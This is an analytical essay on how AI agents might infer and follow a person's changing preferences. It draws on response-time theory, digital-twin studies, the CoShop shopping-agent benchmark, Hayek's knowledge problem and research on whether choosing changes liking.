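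Those assumptions can determine which option a person appears to prefer. Suppose Ruth picks tofu over paneer on six days out of ten, when she values it 1 unit more. On the other four days she picks paneer, which she then values 4 units more. She picks paneer less often but values it more on average. An agent using the logit rule would conclude that she prefers tofu, because the rule assumes that noise is symmetric. If the noise can have any shape, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out, how often someone chooses each option doesn't show which one they prefer on average.

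Ruth's response times would give a hint, since she would pick paneer quickly and tofu slowly. Let p be the share of choices that go to option x, and let F_x(t) be the share of those choices that take no longer than t. F_y(t) is the same for option y. The main theorem is that the person likes x at least as much as y if

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_x(t) for every t.

Whatever time limit we set, the person must have picked x in at least half of the choices made within it. Suppose Helen and Ruth each choose between tofu and paneer 20 times, and each picks tofu 12 times.

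| Choices made within | Helen: tofu | Helen: paneer | Ruth: tofu | Ruth: paneer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 seconds | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 seconds | 11 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Any time | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

If these counts reflect their true habits, Helen prefers tofu, which leads at every limit. Ruth's record doesn't show which she prefers, because her quick choices of paneer may reflect a liking strong enough to outweigh her more frequent choices of tofu.

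If the noise is symmetric, response times can rank options that a person has never compared. Suppose Helen hesitates before picking lentils over chickpeas but picks lentils over tofu at once. Then she should prefer chickpeas to tofu. The test compares percentiles of her response times rather than averages, and the right percentile depends on how often she picks each option. If she picks lentils over chickpeas 60% of the time and over tofu 80% of the time, the theorem compares the 67th percentile of her times for picking lentils over chickpeas with the 25th percentile for picking lentils over tofu.

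Response times don't overcome the limit set by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Someone who always picked the worse option, and picked it faster the worse it was, would make the same choices at the same speeds as someone with the opposite preferences who always picked the better option, and picked it faster the better it was. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues rule out the first kind of person by assumption. Using response times replaces an assumption about noise with an assumption about speed that psychologists have a lot of evidence for.

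The drift-diffusion model gives a sense of how much an agent could learn from the time a person takes to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology. In this model, noisy evidence for the two options builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of them, and the stronger the preference, the sooner this happens on average. Without the times, the model reduces to the logit rule. If an evenly balanced decision takes 10 seconds on average, one that goes the same way 80% of the time averages 8.7 seconds, and one that goes the same way 99% of the time averages 4.3. But the standard deviation for the balanced decision is about 8 seconds, so an agent can learn very little from a single hesitation.

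Decision times are most useful when a person almost always makes the same choice. Suppose Helen's taste for beef weakens so that she would pick it 99 times in 100 instead of 999 in 1,000. An agent that only counted her choices would need more than 500 from before the change and 500 from after it to notice. Her average decision time would rise from 2.9 to 4.3 seconds, which the agent could detect with about 20 decisions from each period. For a larger change, from 95% to 60%, the agent would need fewer decisions if it counted her choices than if it timed them. So an agent could sometimes detect that a strong preference is weakening before any choice changes, provided that nothing else slows her down, such as a child asking for help with homework.

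People also judge how strongly others prefer something from how long they take to respond, including in bargaining, according to experiments cited in *ResponseRank* (2025). *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times are very easy to collect without interrupting the user, and that adding them reduces the number of choices a system needs. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model that sees only someone's choices in its prompt can't adapt to every new person's preferences, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. Echenique and colleagues prove that response times can recover the average preference of an anonymous group even if each member makes only one choice. An average is more useful to a supermarket serving many customers than to an agent acting for Helen alone. Echenique and colleagues add that the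 standard datasets for training language models on human preferences don't yet record response times.

But an agent can only time choices that a person makes. When Helen's agent does the shopping, it can't learn from how quickly she chooses. A decision like Tuesday's, made all at once, also gives the agent no earlier hesitation to detect.

### Signals from the brain and body

Brain recordings can provide evidence of a preference before the person acts on it. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel recorded brain activity while people considered items without having to choose. They used the recordings to predict what people would choose when given the opportunity, including choices about new items and by new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to support a modest claim, that the method is feasible.

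Later work links brain activity to spending decisions. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, people in a scanner saw a picture of a crowdfunding project for two seconds and a description for six, then had four seconds to decide whether to fund it. While they viewed the project, activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex was higher when they went on to fund it. They knew that a decision was coming, so the result is weaker evidence of what we can learn from brain activity when nobody is choosing.

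It is also hard to know what such a signal measures. The review *Beyond Self-Report* describes a study of two brands of cola. When people didn't know which brand they were drinking, activity in a brain region associated with reward matched the preferences they reported. When they knew the brand, areas involved in memory and in modifying emotional responses became more active. The review treats the first response as pure liking and the second as biased by what people know. An agent that buys cola for someone would need to decide which response to follow, and people normally know which brand they are drinking.

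Helen's case is harder still, because if she gave up beef for its effect on the climate, she may enjoy its smell as much as ever. A scanner could correctly detect that pleasure, and an agent that relied on the reading would order the mince even though she has decided not to eat it.

*Beyond Self-Report* describes a cheaper device, a portable headband that uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the outer brain, with some loss of detail. But Helen would still have to put it on and look at groceries, and she could answer a question in less time.

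### Models built from interviews and records

An agent that knew its principal well enough could answer most questions for her. Researchers have built language models for this purpose, often called digital twins. Each one is given detailed information about a person and then asked to answer new questions as that person would.

The best-known result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024). Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model use each transcript to predict that person's answers to a large social survey. The reported accuracy was 85%, against roughly 70% for models given only demographic facts. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that these figures are relative to how accurately people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their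 answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the model predicted 68% of the answers correctly.

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's consistency in repeating their own answers can make the model look better than it is. The comparison is still reasonable, since nobody should expect a model to predict someone better than she predicts herself. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built digital twins from people's answers to about 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%. An earlier study of the same group, using different questions, had found that people repeated their own answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins reached about 92% of the human figure. Random answers scored 62.9%, which is 77% of the human figure.

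Random answers do so well because the measure counts near misses as partly correct. A prediction of 5 when the person says 6 on a seven-point scale counts as 83% accurate. Twins given only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as those given the full information. A better test is whether twins can predict who will answer higher than whom. The full information did help with that, but the average correlation between twins and people was still only about 0.2. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to stereotyping, since twins tend to answer as, for example, an average woman would rather than as the particular woman they represent.

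In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) looked more closely at what such models miss. A crude prediction, the average of everyone else's answers to the question, beat the language models in all four datasets by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The researchers then studied how each person's answers differed from that average. If the average rating for lentils is 4 out of 7 and Helen rates them 6, her difference is 2. Because 2,057 people in one dataset had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues could divide these differences into three parts.

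| Source of the difference from the average answer | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The person tends to answer higher or lower on everything | 6.4% |
| The person has a particular, stable view on this question | 54.8% |
| The answer changed between the two occasions | 38.8% |

Most of what distinguishes one person's answers from other people's is therefore specific to the question. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Knowing someone's age, politics and personality is a poor substitute for having asked her the question before. An agent with two years of her grocery orders has evidence about which foods she likes, so it is better placed than these twins to buy her food, but probably no better placed to pick her a novel.

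Some of the gap comes from the models themselves. A simple statistical method predicted 15.35% of the variance in these differences, compared with the model's 5.28%. It used the same personal records but could also learn from other people's answers to the question. Fine-tuning a model on people's answers gave worse results in both cases that Ahn and colleagues examined. In one of them, the model's answers became almost as widely spread as real ones, but the twins matched the actual individuals less well. The tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but no models released since, which may do better.

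Comparing a twin with people's own consistency has another drawback for an agent that must follow changing preferences. Ahn and colleagues call the 38.8% "noise", meaning only that it changed between the two occasions. If someone became a vegetarian during those four weeks, her change of mind counts as noise. A twin scores well by matching what stays the same, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it could notice Helen's decision.

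### When the person has no answer yet

All these methods are meant to find a preference that already exists, but psychologists have long had evidence that people often form one while answering. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet but demanded a higher price to give up the second. Which bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the researchers asked. The effect of social security numbers on what people would pay also suggests this, because the numbers should not have mattered if people had arrived with a price in mind.

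Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, applied this idea to shopping agents. They object that most agents treat the user as an expert who could describe exactly what she wants if asked. Suppose Helen is buying her first hiking boots. She can state her budget, but she may not know what style she likes until she has seen a few pairs. She also can't say how deep the lugs on the sole should be until somebody explains what lugs are and that their depth affects which ground she can safely walk on.

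Economists call these search, experience and credence features. In CoPref, Saracay and colleagues' model of a user, the agent has to do something different for each kind.

- A question is enough for a search feature, because the user already knows the answer.
- An experience feature needs examples, since she will recognise what she likes only when she sees it.
- A credence feature needs an explanation of something she doesn't know.

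In the model, the user starts with preferences about a few features and gains a new preference whenever the agent mentions another feature in a suitable way. She never forgets a preference or changes her mind.

Saracay and colleagues checked the model by asking 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant was unsure about at least one feature. Of those who asked for examples of a feature, 85% then stated a preference, as did 75% of those who asked for an explanation. Every feature except gender was easy for some participants and not for others, so an agent can't use one fixed list of features to explain.

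The study was small, its participants were mostly young, and none of them actually bought a sweater. Participants counted as having formed a preference if they typed anything into the box, so some of the 85% may have written something just to move on. The study also had no comparison group that was simply asked again. It is stronger evidence that people are often unsure what they want than that seeing a few pictures gives them a preference they would later stand by.

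### Five models as shop assistants

Saracay and colleagues then built a test called CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly, in a catalogue of 26,000 to 40,000 items. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then. The agent succeeds if she picks the target.

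Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. No model that had to learn them in conversation got above 56% on any kind of product.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
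| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The fall from 94.3% to 27.6% is only partly due to unformed preferences, because an agent can also fail to ask about preferences the user already has. In a comparison that separates the two problems, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could have answered any question and 27.7% with users who needed examples or explanations for some features.

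The models behaved as if everyone were an expert. They asked plenty of questions and showed some items, but none of them explained a technical feature without being asked. When a user asked for more detail about an item, they often repeated what she already knew. GPT-4.1 mini, the older and smaller of the two GPT models, had the best average. It used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 often stopped early and did more searching by itself. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue raised its average from 36% to 46%. Giving it the user's purchase history lowered its average to 24%.

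The scores understate how useful these agents would be in a shop, because CoShop counts only the target item as a success, and a real customer might be just as happy with another grey sweater. The rules for sorting features are also odd in places. Saracay and colleagues classified features by comparing each customer's purchases with the catalogue, so every simulated reader needs an explanation before she can have a preference about a book's author, though most real readers can name an author they like. No simulated shopper can say whether she wants a waterproof coat until she has seen one.

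A deeper simplification is that each user's preferences match the target item from the start, though she isn't aware of most of them. The agent can make her aware of them but can't change them. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, by contrast, how people were asked affected which preference they expressed. If Helen's taste in boots depends on which pairs she sees first, there is no hidden target for the agent to find.

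An agent can't learn a preference by asking if the person hasn't formed it yet. The earlier rule for when to ask, from the example of Helen's beef, assumed that she knew the answer. She did, so one question would have been enough. But if the agent asks what lug depth she wants on her boots, she may say "medium" to be polite, and the agent will then store a guess as though it were a preference. It would do better to offer "I don't know" as an answer and, if she chooses it, give her examples or an explanation. Even then, she won't form some preferences until she has walked in the boots.

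### Attention, privacy and questions that steer

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce the effort of finding out what people want. That is plausible, but most of the remaining effort falls on the person answering the questions. CoShop limits agents to 20 questions because people give up when there are too many, and some models use part of that limit on unnecessary questions. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the user had already said clearly. For example, after one user asked for a mystery film, the next question was whether "mystery" was a hard requirement or a strong preference.

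Letting people write freely may take less effort than asking them questions. The essay *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, by Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated market in which customers look for contractors. Most of the benefit came from having a language model read what customers had already written, although follow-up questions had been expected to make the biggest difference. The essay also recounts an experiment by Benjamin Manning, Gili Rusak and John Horton in which people described the job they wanted and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, their effort levelled off and their choices became less stable, whereas a model could apply the written description to one more job at almost no extra cost. These results don't contradict CoShop, because the simulated customers had fixed preferences from the start, so follow-up questions couldn't help them develop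 new ones. For Helen, a short note about food every few months might tell the agent more than a weekly quiz, as long as she remembers to mention beef.

Collecting data can reduce a person's privacy even when the data are free. Echenique and colleagues recommend response times partly because their method works without identifying anyone, but a personal agent's data are always tied to a known person. If a shop could see that Helen picks a certain coffee instantly, it would have a reason to charge her more for it. Written records also contain information about other people. *Individual Turing Test*, by Guo, Ye and colleagues, studied the simulation of one volunteer from more than ten years of private messages, and tested whether acquaintances could pick out the reply most likely to be his or hers. The volunteer agreed to this, but the messages also involved the people he or she was talking to.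 The gain from more data can also be small. Using data from Peng and colleagues' study, Ahn and colleagues found that the model explained 2.2% of the variance in people's differences from the average when it had demographic facts, and 4.4% when it also had the answers to hundreds of questions about personality, thinking and money.

Questions can also steer the answer, even if nobody designed them to. When a person needs examples to form a preference, the agent has to choose them. If it shows Helen ten pairs of new boots, it won't learn that she would have liked a second-hand pair. Explanations can steer the answer too. In the sweater study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations that participants read before stating a preference. An explanation of wool that began with warmth would probably persuade more people to buy it than one that began with itching, even if both were accurate.

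An agent can test for this by asking again on another day, with different examples in a different order. If Helen gives the same answer, she probably has a preference that doesn't depend on the presentation. If her answer changes, the agent has learned that her preference isn't settled, but it has taken twice as much of her attention and still doesn't know which boots to buy.

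## Hayek's knowledge problem applied to one person

Economists have long debated how much one decision-maker can know about other people's wants. In the 1930s and early 1940s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could ever have that information. Several writers now extend his argument to AI agents, although he was writing about millions of people and an agent may serve only one.

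### What Hayek argued

Hayek granted the planners that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if we had all the relevant information, a given system of preferences, and complete knowledge of the available means. But the facts needed for that calculation exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people.

Experts can collect scientific knowledge because it consists of general rules, but they have much more trouble collecting what Hayek called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. A planner works from statistics, which leave out these details because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the planner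 must find a way to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that planning would be far less difficult if a plan could stay in force for years. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) therefore describes central planning as a problem of reaction time as well as of collecting information.

The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can get it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price goes up, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin even though hardly any of them know why.

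Later writers often treat this as three claims in one.

- The knowledge is dispersed among many people.
- Some of it is tacit, so the people who have it can't fully put it into words.
- Some of it comes into being only when people act.

Only the claim about dispersal is plainly in the 1945 essay, which doesn't contain the word "tacit". Hayek's claim there that local knowledge can't enter statistics is weaker than the claim that nobody can express it, since the estate agent could tell a friend about the house. Versions of the other two claims appear in Hayek's 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). There he said that people mostly couldn't recite their most useful skills in detail or report them to a government agency. He also described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused.

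### Dispersed knowledge and a single customer

What Helen knows about her taste in food is all in her own head, so her agent doesn't have to combine the wants of millions of people who disagree. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek distinguished a market, which serves many people's separate ends, from an economy in the strict sense, in which someone deliberately uses resources to serve one ranking of ends. He thought socialists were trying to turn the market into an economy of this kind. A household with one shopper is already such an economy, so his objection doesn't apply to it.

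Helen's agent has other advantages over a planning board. It is in contact with her every day and can ask her a question tonight. It has her own orders rather than an average of hers and Ruth's. She also has little reason to mislead it. A factory manager might tell a planning board that he needs more steel than he does, but Helen gains nothing by pretending to like beef. (She might have a reason to hide her tastes if the agent passed them to a shop that could then charge her more.)

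Giving each person an agent is a form of decentralisation, which Hayek recommended. He allowed that others could use a person's local knowledge if they made the decisions "with his active coöperation", and an agent that asks questions gets some of that cooperation. Part of his argument also supports using agents, because the "man on the spot" needs information from outside, and Helen's agent can compare prices in forty shops much faster than she can.

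Some knowledge is still dispersed, but between Helen and her agent rather than among millions of people. Helen knew something on Tuesday that her agent lacks on Thursday. This is the missing-evidence limit again, which the data-processing inequality states more exactly than Hayek did. Helen could supply the missing evidence in one sentence, whereas a planning board would need constant messages from everybody.

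Hayek's original problem also arises when many agents deal with one another. On her blog, Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling describes markets simulated by Imas and Krishnan. When everyone used agents, congestion reduced welfare by 88%, and adding a price mechanism restored most of the gains. This is a good reason to keep prices, but it has no bearing on whether Helen's agent knows what she wants for dinner.

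### What people know but cannot say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, adopts a finer division from Kiesling. It separates tacit knowledge from inarticulate knowledge, which a person could express but hasn't, and from emergent knowledge, which exists only in the context of an action or exchange. Davidson argues that AI can have information but not these kinds of knowledge, because AI is "an ex-ante, non-market mechanism". That description fits a central planner's computer better than a shopping agent, which buys in a market and can find out whether the customer returned a purchase.

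A person's choices can also convey some of what she can't write down about her attitude to risk. In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang found that about three quarters of subjects conveyed their preferences to an agent at least as well through choices as through words. That share includes ties, which are likely with only 13 questions, so it overstates the advantage of choices. Most subjects (82%) delegated to the agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who handed over their written prompt believed on average that it would do better than their choices, and it did worse.

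Machines have learned other tacit skills in similar ways. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves. *AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay answering people who think AI could run an economy, accepts this but treats driving as an easy case because the range of possible actions is narrow. It gives a harder case, a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is in trouble. Somebody has to decide what to record about such meetings, and may keep the transcript but leave out the handshake and the pauses.

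This objection applies quite well to one person. Helen's agent has a record of the mince she bought but not of the mince she scraped into the bin. A designer could put a camera above the bin, but would first have to realise that what she throws away matters.

### Local knowledge as something to hand over

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models what happens when AI makes local knowledge transferable. For example, a company might have a headquarters and two cafés, each café run by a manager who knows the neighbourhood's tastes. A café's ovens would be worthless to anyone without that knowledge.

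Suppose first that the knowledge can't leave the manager's head. A contract can't specify how hard she must work to learn what the neighbours like. If she owns the ovens, she can still profit from that work after a quarrel with headquarters, so she works harder at it. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the ovens. The business as a whole is therefore better off if she owns them, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's conclusion.

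Now suppose AI can record what she knows. Headquarters can then own the ovens and the knowledge together, and coordinate the cafés. A sufficient condition for central ownership to be better is

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the value before coordination that she could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6.

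Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If there are N similar cafés and it can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed 2.49 if headquarters can handle five cafés, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI makes centralisation more attractive by recording local knowledge and by raising K.

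Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a customer loyal to peppermint ice cream. The local shopkeeper once knew this better than any distant executive, but Walmart can now learn it from its sales data. Centralised instructions are older than modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list exceptions. People may keep an advantage in physical skills, in reading faces and in rare cases with little data. Distance can make central control too slow, as with a rover on Mars, and laws or public opinion may keep a human in charge of decisions such as criminal sentences. Another exception is preferences, which they call "a form of knowledge that machines may always struggle to learn perfectly". They note that prediction works less well when someone's preferences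 are highly idiosyncratic. They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

The model fits a café manager better than it fits Helen because it doesn't account for knowledge going out of date. The manager's knowledge is about other people, so once headquarters has a copy, it knows what she knew. Helen's agent needs knowledge about Helen herself, who keeps changing after the agent has made its copy. The peppermint customer is an easy case because he keeps buying the same thing, and each purchase renews the evidence.

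The part of the model about incentives may matter more to Helen. There, a manager puts less effort into learning when somebody else owns the results. Helen may likewise put less effort into teaching an agent if she can't take its memory with her to another company.

### An agent that corrects its principal

So far the agent has only tried to do what Helen would do. It could also try to do better, for example by buying fewer biscuits than she tends to buy when she's hungry. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) made a Hayekian argument against government attempts at this kind of correction, such as taxes on fatty food. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had defended such policies as giving people what they would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. Rizzo and Whitman replied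 that policymakers can't know what people would choose under those conditions. They listed six things a policymaker would have to find out, which the table applies to Helen.

| What a corrector must know | What this means for Helen's agent |
|---|---|
| Her true preferences | How many biscuits she would want on reflection |
| The size of each bias | How far hunger pushes her above that number |
| What she already does about it | She keeps the biscuits on a shelf she can't reach |
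| How her biases interact | Her impatience and her optimism may partly cancel out |
| What she will stop doing if she gets help | She may give up resisting biscuits at work |
| How people differ in all of this | Little, because the agent serves only her |

The last requirement is a serious problem for a government that has to set the same tax for everybody, but it mostly doesn't apply to an agent that acts for one person. The other five still apply. To see how biases interact, suppose Helen cares too little about her future health, so she buys too few vegetables, but also overestimates how often she will cook, so she buys more than she otherwise would. An agent that corrected only the overestimate would make her diet worse. The size of a bias also varies within one person, as Rizzo and Whitman point out. Helen may be impatient about biscuits but patient about her pension. Rizzo and Whitman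 also note that some people are too farsighted and later regret it.

The agent can find out some of this by asking, which a legislator can't do for each citizen. It can easily ask her about the top shelf, but she may not know how much hunger affects her. Sunstein has since argued that behavioural policy can, or plausibly could, overcome such gaps in knowledge. Rizzo and Whitman dispute this in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*.

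They also predict that policymakers who lack the necessary information will tend to substitute their own preferences. An AI agent might substitute the average person's instead, as the digital twins tended to do. The agent can avoid much of this simply by correcting Helen only when she asks.

### A house that bids for its electricity

Brennan McDavid, Lynne Kiesling and David Chassin (2026) discuss delegation in *Markets, agency, and trust*. As Kiesling summarises it on Knowledge Problem, AI agents move Hayek's problem into the relationship between the agent and its principal rather than solving it. Once an agent can carry out any transaction quickly, telling it what to do is the difficult part. The principal enters some of what they know as settings, the agent infers some more, and the rest comes out only when the principal sees a result and says "That's not what I meant".

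Their worked example is home energy. Knowledge Problem's *Prices, Commands, and the Flexible Grid, Part 2* describes an early trial that Kiesling took part in on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State in 2006 and 2007. Households in the bidding scheme chose a preferred temperature, how far the house could depart from it, and how much price variation they would tolerate. Software turned these settings into bids for electricity, and a market set a new price every five minutes.

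In a simplified example, Helen likes her house at 20°C, and her thermostat offers 10 cents per unit of electricity at that temperature, plus 8 cents for every degree below it. At 19°C it bids 18 cents, and at 18°C it bids 26. If the market price is 22 cents, the heating stays off at 19°C and comes on by the time the house cools to 18°C. Helen doesn't have to watch the price, and no central operator has to know how much she values warmth.

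The trial worked well as a market. Households on the real-time contract saved 27% on their bills and cut their peak demand by 15 to 17%, according to Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*. The trial covered thermostats and, in some homes, water heaters and dryers. TESS, the later platform described in the 2026 paper, also lets home batteries and electric cars bid. A car's bid can include when its owner needs to leave and how much charge she needs by then.

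Lower bills don't show that the thermostats matched their owners' preferences, since a household could also save money by being colder than it wanted. Knowledge Problem says price discovery reveals preferences that devices never fully articulate in advance. This is true of the neighbourhood as a whole, because nobody knew beforehand how much all the households together would pay for power at six o'clock, but it is doubtful for any one household. Helen's bid comes from her settings, and the market adds no information about her. If she catches flu and would pay 40 cents to be warm, the thermostat will go on bidding 18 cents at 19°C until she changes it.

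The system learns about Helen when she gets up and changes the heating. In a comment on Knowledge Problem, one of the paper's authors admits to having overstated how hard it is for people to tell an agent their preferences in advance. The author says that people may not be able to communicate everything, but they can set some parameters and improve them by trial and error. Trial and error suits heating because Helen feels a mistake within the hour and can fix it at once. It would work much less well for a pension, where she might not notice a mistake for thirty years.

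### Agents that negotiate

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines agents that bid for power and also bargain for their owners over noise, traffic and pollution. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. A delivery lorry's agent might pay residents a fee for driving down their street, or take another route if the fee was too high. Even "tacit desires", such as how much quiet a newborn's nap requires, would become prices that other agents could read.

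Suppose a builder wants to drill next door to Helen on Sunday morning. His agent and hers can instantly find out whether he will pay more than she asks, but the negotiation doesn't determine what she should ask. If her agent guesses $20 when she would have wanted $200, the builder's agent will accept, and everyone else will think Helen sold her quiet willingly. She will learn of the mistake when the drilling starts, and by then she may be bound by a contract.

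Krier accepts that an agent's model of its owner will never be perfect and says the model should follow the owner's own changes over time. He thinks the hardest part of the scheme is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and showing that it is, and he relies largely on competition between providers to improve alignment. He also leaves open whether agents should correct their owners' quirks. For example, people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, and an agent that ignored this difference would be correcting its owner in the way Rizzo and Whitman warn about.

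### Preferences that form in the act of choosing

The discussion so far has assumed that Helen has a preference to communicate. Buchanan (1982), in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, argued that people don't bring complete utility functions to their market choices. An economist can look back at a series of choices and describe a function that the person acted "as if" to maximise, but Buchanan thought the choosing generated that function. If people did have complete functions beforehand, a designer who knew them all could produce the market's results by decree, and the only advantage of markets would be that they need less information. But Buchanan held that people don't know what they will choose until they enter the process, so it is logically impossible for even an omniscient designer to know, unless we rule out free will. Rizzo (2014) reads him as treating choice as a process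 of invention.

If Buchanan is right, Helen's agent has nothing to find before she chooses, and better data can't help. But his conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. A diner may not know what she will order while the waiter who has served her for ten years knows perfectly well. Buchanan needs the further assumption that free choices are unpredictable, and many of them aren't, including most of those in the lottery experiment. This doesn't prove that the subjects had a utility function all along, but an agent can fill a basket without settling that question. (The idea that a person's commitment can settle a hard choice is a separate one, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone could have predicted her.)

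Cosmos Institute makes a related argument with the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. The essay concludes that the preference for the Walkman was partly a consequence of its existence, and that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced it. This is a fair criticism of surveys, but Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars, so their behaviour already hinted at the demand. An existing wish to have music everywhere explains the story at least as well as a wish created by the product.

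Hayek's claim in 1968 was more modest. He argued that competition discovers facts, which must in some sense already exist to be discovered. He also thought that nobody could measure how well it does this in the cases that matter, because the tester would have to know all the facts in advance. An agent is easier to test, because it can bring someone a new dish and ask whether she liked it.

That possibility weakens the argument against delegation. Helen may not know which boots she likes until she has walked in them, but someone else can order two pairs for her to try. Similarly, participants in the sweater study behind CoShop often stated a preference after seeing examples they hadn't looked for themselves. In such cases, the person needs to experience the options but doesn't have to select them. Delegation removes a source of preferences only if the act of choosing changes what people like.

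### Whether choosing changes liking

Psychologists have studied this question since 1956, when Jack Brehm asked women to rate household articles such as a toaster and a portable radio. Each woman then chose one of two articles to keep, and afterwards rated them all again. When her first ratings of the two had been close, her rating of the chosen one tended to go up and her rating of the rejected one to go down. Brehm proposed that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, and reduce the discomfort by changing how much they like it.

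In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this method can produce the same result when nobody's liking has changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio, but she rates both at 5 because people's ratings contain random errors. Offered a choice, she will probably take the toaster. When she rates the two again, with new random errors, her ratings will average 6 and 4. The gap has grown by two points, although she likes both as much as before. Her choice only gave the researcher information about what she already liked.

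Chen and Risen checked this by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. By the second rating, the items they later chose had already risen relative to the ones they later rejected, so the choice can't have caused the change. In 2015, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was too general, because a reasonable model of choice can meet all the proof's assumptions without predicting a wider gap between chosen and rejected items. The method is still flawed, and we can't tell from Brehm's result alone how much people's liking changed.

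One way to correct for this is to subtract the change found in people who rate the options twice before choosing. If the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected options grows by 0.5 points among people who choose between the two ratings, and by 0.3 among those who choose afterwards, only 0.2 points count as an effect of choosing. In 2021 Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined studies that had avoided the flaw and still found a small to moderate effect.

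Another approach is to prevent existing preferences from guiding the choice. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan did this in 2010 with holiday destinations. They told people that two destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols. Each person picked one, then learned which destination they had supposedly chosen. They later rated that destination more highly than before. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't rise.

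Choosing does seem to create some liking, though far less than Buchanan's argument requires. In most of these experiments people already had an opinion of every option, and choosing only shifted it. An agent could allow for the shift by assuming that Helen will like whatever she picks a little more afterwards. But if the holiday experiment is a guide, picking for her won't produce that extra liking. She might like boots she chose herself slightly more than the identical pair chosen by her agent. Nobody has shown whether such small differences add up over years of delegated shopping.

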